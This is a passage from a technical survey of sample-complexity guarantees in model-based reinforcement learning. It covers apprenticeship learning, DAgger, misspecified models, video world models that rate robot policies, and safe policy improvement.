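The third step combines the first two. After the demonstrations, $\theta$ is behind in loss by a margin proportional to $N_T$, and the probability that it ever catches up is exponentially small in $N_T$. Regression picks the row with the smallest loss, so it very probably never picks $\theta$.

The argument so far covers only one wrong row, and there are infinitely many. In the fourth step, Abbeel and Ng use a covering argument to replace the continuum of possible rows with a fine grid. Neighbouring rows have nearly the same loss, so it is enough to rule out the inaccurate grid points by a small margin. With sixteen coefficients and 1,000 values for each, the grid has $10^{48}$ points. But the failure probability for each point falls exponentially as the margin grows, and $\ln 10^{48}$ is only about 111, so an extra margin of $222\sigma^2$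 is enough to cover them all.

Theorem 9 follows from Lemma 8, Proposition 7 and the simulation lemma. With enough demonstrations, every model that the agent fits gives the teacher's policy a value within the chosen tolerance of its true value. A sufficient number of demonstrations is polynomial in $1/\alpha$, $1/\delta$, $H$, $R_{\max}$, $n_S$, $n_A$ and the sizes of $A$ and $B$. Unlike the bound for tables, it also depends on the number of later trials. This is probably because small differences in loss between neighbouring grid points add up over more records, which calls for a finer grid.

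The conference paper doesn't give the exponents in these polynomials and leaves the full proofs to a longer version, but the proof sketch suggests that the exponents are large. Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible change per record, so applying it directly requires $N_T$ to grow like $1/(\eta^2\varepsilon^4)$. With $\varepsilon$ proportional to $\alpha/H^2$ and $\eta$ to $\alpha/H$, this is at least $H^{10}/\alpha^6$. Using the gambler's argument on the demonstrations too would reduce this to about $1/(\eta\varepsilon^2)$, or $H^5/\alpha^3$, the same powers as for tables.

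### Why the search has to end

As in the finite case, a policy that fails its test was overrated, so it has probability at least $\alpha/(16HR_{\max})$ per trial of visiting a badly modelled pair. By Proposition 7, the predicted mean at such a pair is off by more than

$$\mu=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\alpha}{16H^2R_{\max}}.$$

The finite proof adds up a limit on visits for each pair, which doesn't work with infinitely many pairs. Abbeel and Ng instead use a result that Kakade and Ng proved in 2005 about regression on a stream of data. Their Lemma 10 limits the number of errors larger than $\mu$ in $N$ iterations of $k_1$ trials each to

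$$C\,k_1\sqrt{k_1N}\,(\log k_1N)^3,$$

where $C$ is a polynomial in $1/\mu$, $H$ and the dimensions, among other things. For fixed $k_1$, this grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt N$. But $N$ failed policies produce at least about $\alpha N/(16HR_{\max})$ such errors, which is proportional to $N$. Beyond some number of iterations the failures would have to produce more large errors than Lemma 10 permits, so the algorithm must already have stopped.

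Solving for the crossing point gives

$$N\approx\frac{256\,C^2H^2R_{\max}^2k_1^3}{\alpha^2}$$

up to logarithms. With $k_1$ around half a million, as in the small finite system, the factor $k_1^3$ alone exceeds $10^{17}$. Most of that comes from crediting each iteration with a single trial, as the finite proof also does. Counting the errors in all $k_1$ trials reduces $k_1^3$ to $k_1$. (The published sketch ignores that $k_1$ itself depends on $N$. The dependence from Hoeffding's inequality is only logarithmic, so the linear count still overtakes the other one.)

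Mania, Jordan and Recht later removed the square root. They add up the products $\phi\phi^\top$ of all feature vectors so far in a matrix $M$, where $\phi$ now includes the controls. The quantity $\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi$ is large when a new vector points in a direction with little data. Each new vector for which it is at least $\beta$ multiplies the determinant of $M$ by at least $1+\beta$, and vectors of limited length can't increase the determinant that fast for long. With sixteen features, vectors no longer than $\sqrt2$, the identity matrix as the starting $M$ and $\beta=0.1$, their formula allows about 2,200 such vectors, however long the agent runs. Regression errors are large only in these poorly covered directions. If the agent refits after every step, the bound on the number of large errors therefore grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of trials instead of its square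 root.

### Later rates, mostly without a teacher

Later work on the same kind of dynamics gives explicit rates, but it mostly compares the agent with the best possible policy. Such a bound also covers the teacher if the teacher's policy is among those the agent may choose. The agent explores instead of relying on demonstrations.

In *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl and Littman used a slightly modified version of Abbeel and Ng's model and let an adversary choose the inputs. Their regression method can return "don't know" when a new input differs too much from past data. With $n$ features it does so at most about $n^3/\varepsilon^4$ times, ignoring logarithms, and its other predictions are very probably accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The agent assumes the maximum reward wherever the method returns "don't know", as R-max does, and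 acts nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. It needs each regression to have an accuracy proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/\sqrt n$, which raises the bound to about $n^5/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$ "don't know" answers per state variable. For sixteen features, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 1 out of a possible 10, this bound is about $10^{14}$.

Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, obtained much smaller numbers. They bound the regret, which is the total cost of all $T$ trials minus what the best controller in a chosen class would have paid on average. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, $d_\phi$ features and $d_x$ state variables, their algorithm LC³ has expected regret of order

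$$\sqrt{d_\phi(d_\phi+d_x)H^3T},$$

ignoring logarithms. Dividing by $T$ shows that the average excess cost falls to $\alpha$ after about $d_\phi(d_\phi+d_x)H^3/\alpha^2$ trials. For sixteen features, twelve state variables, ten steps and $\alpha=1$, this comes to 448,000 trials. The constant in the theorem can be as high as 20, which would multiply the number by 400.

Part of the improvement comes from a sharper simulation lemma. If $J(\pi)$ is the real expected cost of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ the cost in the model, then

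$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\le\sqrt{H\,V(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\min\left\{\frac{e_t^2}{\sigma^2},1\right\}\right]},$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the predicted mean at step $t$ and $V(\pi)$ is the average of the squared total cost on the real system. The left-hand side is the amount by which the model overrates the policy. For a policy whose total cost is usually about 1 instead of 10, the bound is ten times smaller, and nobody has to fix a maximum cost in advance.

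In each trial, LC³ optimistically picks the model with the lowest achievable cost among those still consistent with the data, and runs the best policy for that model. This leads it to try states where the cost might be low. Finding this policy is NP-hard in general, and Kakade and colleagues assume that a planner can do it. In their experiments, they instead draw one plausible model at random and plan with it.

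For linear systems with quadratic costs, the standard textbook problem in control, exploitation policies do better than the general theory suggests. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied an agent that fits the matrices $A$ and $B$ and then computes the best controller as if the fit were exact. If the coefficients are off by a small $\varepsilon$, the controller's cost exceeds the optimum by order $\varepsilon^2$, because the cost is flat near its minimum. After $N$ samples $\varepsilon$ is usually of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the excess cost is of order $1/N$. The earlier guarantee, for a controller designed to withstand model errors, was of order $1/\sqrt N$. Cutting the excess cost tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data with the simple method, compared with a hundred times as much under the earlier guarantee.

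The simple method has the faster rate, but it needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ before its controller is guaranteed even to keep the system stable. The bound contains the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices, so if that number is 2, the factor is 32,768. With moderate uncertainty, the cautious controller has the better guarantee, and experiments by Dean and colleagues showed the same pattern.

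| Work | What the bound limits | Rate, ignoring logarithms | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Iterations until a policy passes | Polynomial, exponents not given | The teacher |
| Strehl and Littman | "Don't know" answers per regression | $n^3/\varepsilon^4$ | The best policy |
| Kakade and colleagues | Total excess cost in $T$ trials | $\sqrt{d_\phi(d_\phi+d_x)H^3T}$ | The best controller in a class |
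| Mania and colleagues, linear control | Excess cost after $N$ samples | $1/N$ | The best controller |
| Mania and colleagues, identification | Error in the coefficients after $T$ steps | $\sqrt{kH/T}$ for $k$ features | The true coefficients |

Two papers extend the theory to broader classes of dynamics. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers nonlinear systems that run without resets, including models with $p$ adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. The regret after $N$ steps is of order $\sqrt{d_uNp}$, where $d_u$ is the number of controls. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of samples an agent needs for a nearly optimal policy if it collects them before it learns the reward. The first bound assumes that the agent can sample any state and action.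 Without this assumption, the bound grows by a factor of $H$. Neither paper compares the agent with a teacher.

How an agent without a teacher should gather its data depends heavily on whether the system is linear. In a linear system, adding random noise to the controls is enough to learn every coefficient. Mania, Jordan and Recht give a nonlinear system where this fails. At each step, the state is halved and the control, a vector of length at most 1, is added to it. When the state is more than 1.5 from the origin, a different, unknown matrix governs the dynamics. In many dimensions, random controls of length 1 are nearly orthogonal to each other, so the state typically stays about 1.15 from the origin and almost never enters the outer region. Controls of length 1 in a constant direction bring it there in three steps. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) adds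 that an agent need not learn everything. In its one-dimensional example, nine of the twelve unknown coefficients do not affect the best controller, but an error in one of the others changes the dynamics at the goal.

Kakade and colleagues tested exploration in a simulated maze. With its best setting, their method reached the goal within 50 trials in every run, and after 25 on average. Random movement never reached the goal, nor did a method that models its own uncertainty but doesn't explore. The exploitation policies in the 2005 algorithm could fail in the same way if nobody had demonstrated a route.

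Mania, Jordan and Recht's method repeatedly plans a path to a poorly known region, tries to follow it and refits the model. Their theorem assumes the method starts with records that cover every direction in feature space well enough to plan with. A teacher could supply such records, but only by varying the controls more than good flying usually requires. Abbeel and Ng's theorem doesn't require that coverage, because the model only has to be accurate where the teacher goes.

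## When no model in the class is correct

The guarantees for continuous systems assume that the real dynamics obey $x_{t+1}=A\phi(x_t)+Bu_t+w_t$ for some $A$ and $B$. This is the realizable case, in which the model class contains the real dynamics. Few real machines satisfy the assumption exactly. For example, if an aircraft responds to its controls one step late, the next state depends on an earlier control setting that the current state doesn't include, and no $A$ and $B$ can reproduce that. A guarantee is agnostic if it holds even when every model in the class is wrong.

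Suppose that one unit of control changes a helicopter's speed by 1.0 in slow flight but only by 0.4 in fast flight, and that the model has a single coefficient $b$ for both. If the control movements are equally large in both regimes, least squares gives

$$b=1.0\,p+0.4\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of records from slow flight. A teacher who flies slowly produces $b=1.0$, which is exactly right for the teacher's policy. The agent then tries fast policies, and once they supply nine-tenths of the records, $b$ has fallen to 0.46. The model now predicts fast flight fairly well, but it is off by 0.54 for the teacher's flight. More data in the same proportions will not change $b$.

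The earlier proof that later data cannot spoil the fit relied on the true coefficients having the smallest average squared error wherever the agent flies. Here, no coefficient has the smallest error everywhere. In fast flight, 0.4 has a smaller average error than 1.0, so enough fast trials outweigh any advantage that the demonstrations gave to 1.0. The agent can then get stuck with a mediocre fast policy, as it did with the cautious policy when the model underrated the teacher's manoeuvre, but this time the new records also move $b$ further from the value that suits the teacher.

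### The coverage coefficient

How much damage a wrong model does depends on how well the data match the policies that the agent rates with it. Ross and Bagnell measure this match with a coverage coefficient. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that shows action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends on that pair on the real system. Then

$$c_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

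If a policy spends 20% of its steps on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, its coefficient is at least 20. If a policy uses a pair that never appears in the data, its coefficient is infinite. The coefficient cannot be below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1. The teacher's policy has a coefficient of exactly 1 when the data consist of the teacher's demonstrations.

Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the model's variation distance from the truth, averaged over the data. Averaged over the steps of $\pi$, the distance is then at most $c_\pi\bar\varepsilon$, and by the averaged form of the simulation lemma the model misjudges the policy's utility by at most $c_\pi H^2R_{\max}\bar\varepsilon$. An agent that fits a model once and plans with it makes this error twice, for the policy $\hat\pi$ it picks and for the policy $\pi'$ it wants to match. If $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$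 in the model, then

$$U(\hat\pi)\ge U(\pi')-\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}-(c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'})\,H^2R_{\max}\,\bar\varepsilon.$$

This is Ross and Bagnell's first theorem in the notation used here. They work with discounted costs over an endless run, and their $H$ is the factor that converts model error into error in total cost, not the number of steps. It equals $\gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the range of the cost per step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=1$ it is 90, close to the 100 that $H^2R_{\max}$ gives for ten steps with $R_{\max}=1$.

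No method can avoid $c_{\pi'}$, since an agent can't expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The trouble comes from $c_{\hat\pi}$, because nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before fitting the model, and searching for a highly rated policy tends to lead to places with little data. Ross and Bagnell constructed examples in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof would not remove $c_{\hat\pi}$.

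Uniform data would limit the damage, because if all state-action pairs have equal shares, no coefficient can exceed $|S||A|$, or 20 in the small system with ten states and two actions. But the agent can collect such data only if it can put the system into any state. If it can only start from the usual start states and run some base policy, $c_{\hat\pi}$ can be infinite and $\hat\pi$ arbitrarily worse than the base policy.

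### Half of every batch from the teacher

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is a small change to the loop of fitting, planning and testing. In each iteration, the agent collects a batch of records. It draws about half of them from $\nu$, now called the exploration distribution, and the other half from trials of its current policy $\pi_i$. It then refits the model to all the data so far and computes the next policy. The exploration distribution can be the teacher's demonstrations or, for instance, states scattered around a desired flight path. (The method is called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, after an imitation-learning algorithm that it extends.)

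The reason for the even split takes one line. Write $e(\cdot)$ for the average variation distance of the model in iteration $i$ under a given distribution of pairs, and $\rho_i$ for the distribution of the batch. The two errors that matter are $e(d_{\pi_i})$ for the current policy and at most $c_{\pi'}\,e(\nu)$ for the comparison policy. Since $c_{\pi'}\ge1$,

$$e(d_{\pi_i})+c_{\pi'}\,e(\nu)\;\le\;c_{\pi'}\big[e(d_{\pi_i})+e(\nu)\big]=2c_{\pi'}\,e(\rho_i).$$

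A model that predicts the batch well therefore estimates the values of both policies well. The coefficient $c_{\pi_i}$ does not appear, because the batch contains the policy's own steps.

One difficulty remains. The agent computes $\pi_i$ from the model, so it has to fit the model before the batch exists. Ross and Bagnell use results from online learning, which studies predictors that must commit themselves before each new batch of data arrives, even if an adversary picks the batch. A learner has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. For many common losses, refitting to all past data with a penalty on large coefficients has this property, with an average regret that typically falls like $1/\sqrt N$ over $N$ iterations. The second theorem follows:

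$$\max_i U(\pi_i)\ge U(\pi')-\bar\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}-2c_{\pi'}H^2R_{\max}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}).$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the average planning error, and $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average distance that any one model in the class achieves over all the batches.

If exploration data makes up a share $w$ of each batch instead of half, then by the same reasoning the factor $2c_{\pi'}$ becomes the larger of $1/(1-w)$ and $c_{\pi'}/w$. For a comparison policy with coefficient 1, reducing the share from half to 1% raises the factor from 2 to 100. The 2005 algorithm uses no exploration data in any batch after the demonstrations, so this bound gives no guarantee for it.

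The term $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ does not shrink with more data. In the example with one coefficient, an even split keeps $b$ at 0.7, which is off by 0.3 in both regimes. If the best model in a class has an average distance of 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of 2 in ten-step trials with $R_{\max}=1$ and $c_{\pi'}=1$, where the largest possible utility is 11. In 100-step trials it allows a loss of 200, which exceeds the largest possible utility of 101, so it guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell say that either the agent finds a good policy, or no model in the class has a low error on the pooled data and the engineer needs a better class. With a single fit, by contrast, the policy can fail even when the training error is low.

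When the class does contain the truth, the theorem gives a sample complexity. For a table, the required number of records is of order

$$\frac{c_{\pi'}^2|S|^2|A|H^4R_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac1\delta.$$

In the small system with $c_{\pi'}=1$, this is about six million, up to a constant. The powers match those in the rough calculation of how many trials can go to overrated policies, after converting trials to steps. The factor $|S|^2|A|$ reflects the number of entries in the table, and a simpler class of models can remove it. For one class of deterministic models, Ross and Bagnell derive a number that doesn't depend on the number of states.

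The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or a mixture that picks one of the policies at random at the start of each trial. To find the best one, the agent has to measure returns on the real system. Ross and Bagnell report that the last policy often does equally well, but they can prove this only if the distribution of visited states converges over successive policies.

### The simulated helicopter

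Ross and Bagnell tested the method on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The first task was to hover in strong random disturbances, with the controls acting either immediately or one step late. A linear model of the current state cannot represent the delay. Each method collected 100 transitions per iteration, for 50 iterations without the delay and 100 with it. The second task was a nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles an axis four times with its nose pointing inwards. For this task, each method used a separate linear model for each moment of the manoeuvre and collected 500 transitions per iteration for 100 iterations. All results are averages over 20 repetitions.

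The teacher was a controller computed from a linearized version of the simulator's true equations. Ross and Bagnell tried three exploration distributions: the teacher's flights, the same flights with noise added to the controls, and random points near the desired path. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three, while a single fit did so with only one in each version of the task. The iterative method eventually hovered better than the teacher, whose linearized equations were inaccurate in the states that disturbances pushed it into. The iterative method also beat the single fit on the funnel maneuver with every exploration distribution.

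The 2005 method, which used demonstrations only in the first iteration, improved on the initial hovering policy and then reached a plateau. In the funnel it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of demonstrations after the first iteration. In the hovering task without delay, the first batch makes up only 2% of the data by the end, so it can have little effect on a model fit to all the data.

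That explanation fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two methods also received different amounts of teacher data. With the teacher as the exploration distribution, the iterative method received about 2,500 teacher transitions in that task, while the 2005 method received 100. At 0.05 seconds per step, 100 transitions are five seconds of flight, far fewer than the 2005 theorem requires. Testing an agent that received all 2,500 at the start would show whether the total or the balance matters more.

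These flights took place in a simulator. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* refers to a picture from Ng's group of a real helicopter flying upside down under computer control. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) cites a 2007 paper by Abbeel and colleagues as one of the few notable exceptions to the general failure of model-based methods on large problems.

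### Fitting the model to the decision

If every model in the class is wrong somewhere, the agent has to choose where to accept errors. With maximum likelihood, it chooses by predictive accuracy alone. In his commentary on the 2005 paper, Langford objected to separating this choice from planning because, in general, he thought learning methods should avoid "double approximation".

*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which fitting a model by maximum likelihood leads to a bad plan. In a branching system, one early choice determines whether the agent ends up in a heavily penalized state, and little else matters. The class contains two models. One is right about that choice but wrong everywhere else, and the other is wrong only about that choice. Maximum likelihood selects the second because it makes fewer mistakes, and the planner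 then gets the early choice wrong.

Their alternative starts from an exact expression for the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the teacher. For trials of fixed length it reads

$$U(\pi_T)-U(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_T}[\hat A_t]+\mathbb E_{\pi_T}[\Delta_t]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\Delta_t]\Big).$$

The subscripts show which policy visits the states on the real system. $\hat A_t$ is the gain that the model predicts if the agent takes the teacher's action once, at step $t$, and otherwise follows $\hat\pi$. $\Delta_t$ measures the error in the model's next state in terms of value. It is the average of $\hat V_{t+1}$ over the real next states minus its average over the modelled ones. Throughout, $\hat V$ is the value of $\hat\pi$ in the model, which the agent can compute.

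The usual argument applies the simulation lemma once to each policy, so it needs the model's value function for the teacher's policy as well. An agent that knows the teacher only from recordings can't compute that function, so it has to assume the worst case, that any mistake may lose all the remaining reward. Under that assumption, the problem is again one of plain prediction error.

With the new expression, the planner also only has to ensure that, in the states the teacher visits, none of the teacher's actions looks much better than what $\hat\pi$ does. It doesn't have to find the best policy in the model, which can take a number of simulated steps that grows exponentially with the horizon. But the coverage coefficient now multiplies the planning error too, so a poor exploration distribution does more harm than in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

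Vemula and colleagues built two algorithms on this. LAMPS keeps maximum likelihood and changes only the planner. In a simulated task from Ross and Bagnell's paper, where a helicopter had to follow a desired trajectory despite noise, LAMPS found a better policy than their method from the same amount of data, with far fewer calls to the planner's most expensive routine. LAMPS-MM also changes the fit. For each recorded transition it penalizes

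$$\big|\hat V(s')-\mathbb E_{s''\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[\hat V(s'')]\big|,$$

the gap between the value of the state that followed and the average value that the model predicts. In the branching example it learned to pick the useful model more often, while maximum likelihood settled on the other one. In a second test, the real system was linear with coefficients that changed over time, the models had constant coefficients, and only the final state and the control effort carried a cost. LAMPS-MM quickly approached the teacher's performance, because it only had to predict the final state, while the standard method converged slowly.

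Vemula and colleagues say that the error of this loss goes to zero if the class contains the true model. That is correct for deterministic dynamics, but with random outcomes the loss can be lower for a model that overestimates a policy's value than for the true model. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a crash worth 0 otherwise. The true model predicts an average of 8, and its expected loss is $0.8\times2+0.2\times8=3.2$. A model that leaves out the crash predicts 10 and has an expected loss of 2. Squaring the gap would avoid this, because the average squared gap is smallest when the model predicts the true mean.

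LAMPS-MM is also hard to use on large systems, where the agent can only approximate the value function. Fitting and planning now reduce parts of the same quantity, but they remain separate steps, so this only partly answers Langford's objection.

### Rewards for impossible states

Talvitie points out that a wrong model can also cause problems when an agent simulates several steps. The agent feeds each predicted state back into the model, which can then produce states that never occur on the real system. Even a perfect reward function provides no information about those states.

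The example is a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, and a hit in the middle of a target adds 20. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the 7-by-5-pixel patch around it. When a bullet is just under a target, some pixels that should change are too far from the bullet for their patches to include it, so the model draws a garbled explosion. The best reward for that image would be 20, because in the real game the bullet has hit the middle. But no record from the real game contains the image, and a reward function can give it any value and still be correct for every state that can occur.

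Talvitie's solution is to run the model and the real system side by side with the same actions, then train on the pairs. The dynamics model learns to predict the next real state from its own flawed state, and the reward model learns to give the flawed state the reward that the real system paid at that step. If $s_t$ is the real state, $z_t$ the model's state and $\hat R$ the learned reward, the average error in predicted value is at most

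$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big].$$

The model's images may be wrong at every step as long as the rewards match. Talvitie reports that matching the rewards sometimes improved control dramatically when the dynamics model was flawed.

The theorem requires a deterministic system and a blind policy, one whose actions don't depend on the current state. If the real system's outcome depends on a coin flip and a perfect model simulates a separate flip, the two disagree half the time, and the formula counts those disagreements as model errors. Talvitie's planner meets the blind-policy condition by simulating each possible first action followed by, for example, random actions. A helicopter controller isn't blind because it reacts to what the aircraft does, so the bound doesn't cover its rating.

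### Video models that rate robot policies

Robotics researchers now face the same problem with models whose states are camera images. A video model takes the first image of a scene and the robot's actions and generates the images that should follow. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a policy's utility is its success rate. Nobody expects these models to be correct in every detail, but researchers hope to use them to compare policies before, or instead of, running every policy on a robot.

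Studies usually report two measures of agreement. Pearson's correlation $r$ is 1 if predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is based on pairs of policies that the model puts in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate among its misordered pairs, then averages these differences over all policies, so 0 is perfect. Neither measure changes if every predicted success rate is off by the same amount. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation as a key measure and also tests whether the model preserves each policy's risks.

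In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested a video model against a physics simulator, where they could easily measure true success rates. They rated OpenVLA, a policy that had supplied part of the training data, on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its actions. The first row of the table averages the four groups with equal weight.

| Policy | True success rate | Model's rating |
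|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasize that the model ranks the three noisy policies correctly, but their results also show both errors that can make an agent fall short of its teacher. The model underrates the familiar policy by about 0.24 and overrates the least noisy copy by 0.41, so an agent choosing between them would pick the copy, which almost always fails. The two ratings differ by less than the standard error of 0.15, so their order could be chance, but the overrating is much too large to be chance. The vision-language model used as the judge rarely labeled a failure as a success, which suggests that the false successes came from the videos.

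*WorldGym*, a later version of the paper, reports that the ratings of several real-robot policies correlate highly with their real success rates.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WorldEval*, compared four policies in more than 1,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. On three of their tasks the average correlation was 0.942 and the average MMRV 0.044, compared with 0.411 and 0.261 for a physics simulation of the same tasks. They aim only to rank policies and don't claim to predict exact success rates. Agreement across three tasks is more convincing than a high correlation on one, which is weak evidence with only four policies because two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers would have a correlation above 0.9 one time in twenty.

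The most thorough comparison with real robots is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to produce matching views from four cameras, then used it to rate eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The study included more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

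The team also edited the first image to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the team's best policy, the model correctly predicted which changes would hurt performance most ($r=0.86$, MMRV 0.06). It also revealed dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a nearby human hand, and when asked to close a laptop, it did so with scissors on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the team staged the scenes with props. But the episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

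Several models from 2026 err in the other direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) rated three policies on three tasks, and both models it compared made the tasks easier than they were in reality. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model tended to show a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to the model's predictions puts the rating of a policy that never succeeds at about 9%. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and nearly removed the bias, though the predictions were compared with results from a physics simulation. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on a robot's unsupervised play and found a correlation of 0.877 with real success rates. It also shows how imagined successes distort a rating.

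The highest agreement comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), with $r=0.983$ and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies in 90 real sessions each. Its model received the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken. Rating an untested policy is harder because the policy has to choose its actions in response to the model's own images, so errors in those images can change what it does next.

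Even a model's ranking of two policies can depend on how many refinement steps it uses to generate video. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order, when they used only two steps.

None of the bounds so far turns such agreement into a guarantee. The simulation lemma applies in principle, but a generated image almost never matches the real one pixel for pixel. For nearly deterministic scenes, the variation distance is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows any error. Ross and Bagnell's theorem needs a class in which some model has a small distance, so it gives no useful guarantee either. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the real trials, but it covers only the policies tested in them and is loose when there are few trials. At 95% confidence, it puts the true success rate within 0.30 of the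 observed rate for the 20 real trials per policy in *PlayWorld*, and within 0.61 for the five per task and policy in *Persistent Robot World Models*.

Ranking existing policies correctly is also an easier test for a model than searching for the policy it rates highest. The DeepMind team trained its policies on real demonstrations and did not select them for doing well in the video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A planner that maximizes the model's rating tends to produce such policies. Quevedo and colleagues raised a policy's rating far above its true success rate with only a little random noise, without any search for flaws.

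## Rejecting a policy before it is ever run

In Quevedo and colleagues' test, the video model rated a noisy copy of a robot policy above the original, although the copy almost always failed. An agent that relied on those ratings would have discovered the mistake only by running the copy. When a single bad trial can destroy a helicopter, the designer may make a stronger demand. Using only data already collected, the agent must return a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

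$$U(\pi)\ge U(\pi_T)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the data don't establish this for any other policy, the agent keeps the teacher's.

An agent could meet this demand by never replacing the teacher, so a useful method must also find the improvements that the data support. The agent must be able to keep using the teacher's policy, which is easy if the teacher is an existing control program. If the teacher is a human pilot who left only recordings, the fallback is to leave the pilot at the controls.

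### Three policies and their margins of error

Suppose the estimated utilities are 8 ± 0.2 for the teacher, 9 ± 0.5 for policy A and 10 ± 4 for policy B. The agent can accept A, because A is worth at least 8.5 and the teacher at most 8.2, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.3. B has the highest estimate but may be worth only 6, so the agent can't accept it yet. B may still be the best of the three, and if more records narrowed its estimate to 10 ± 1, the agent could accept it too.

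This reasoning works only if all the ranges are correct. A system with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies that pick a fixed action in each state. If each range had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 51 would be wrong on average, and a search for the best policy would tend to find policies whose ranges are too high. The agent can avoid this by deriving every range from one set of dynamics models. A policy's range then runs from its lowest to its highest utility across those models. If the set contains the real dynamics, every range is correct, however many policies the agent compares.

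For a finite system, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, build such a set from the counts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the variation distance between the real and the estimated next-state distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N(s,a)}\ln\frac{|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

at every state-action pair. With ten states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, a pair with 100 records has a limit of 0.25. For a pair with six records or fewer the limit exceeds 1, so the set allows any distribution there.

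### Why the difference is easier to bound

Comparing two policies' ranges of possible utility can reject a policy that is certainly better than the teacher's. In Petrik and colleagues' example, the teacher's policy and an alternative both pass through a poorly known state and take the same action there. What follows is worth either 10 or −10 to both policies, but the alternative earns 1 more on the way, so its utility is 11 or −9. The comparison rejects the alternative because its lowest utility, −9, is below the teacher's highest, 10, although it beats the teacher by exactly 1 in both cases. The same comparison would reject the teacher's policy as its own replacement, since its lowest utility, −10, is also below 10.

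The remedy is to compare the two policies inside each model before looking for the worst case. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of plausible models and $U_P$ the utility in model $P$. The agent picks

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[U_P(\pi)-U_P(\pi_T)\big].$$

The teacher's gain over itself is 0 in every model, so the maximum cannot be negative. If the real dynamics are in $\mathcal P$, it follows that $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as the teacher's policy.

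The best choice may have to be random. Suppose there are two plausible models and two alternatives to the teacher's action. One alternative beats the teacher by 1 in the first model and ties in the second, and the other does the reverse. Each alternative alone guarantees a gain of 0, but a coin flip between them guarantees an average gain of 0.5.

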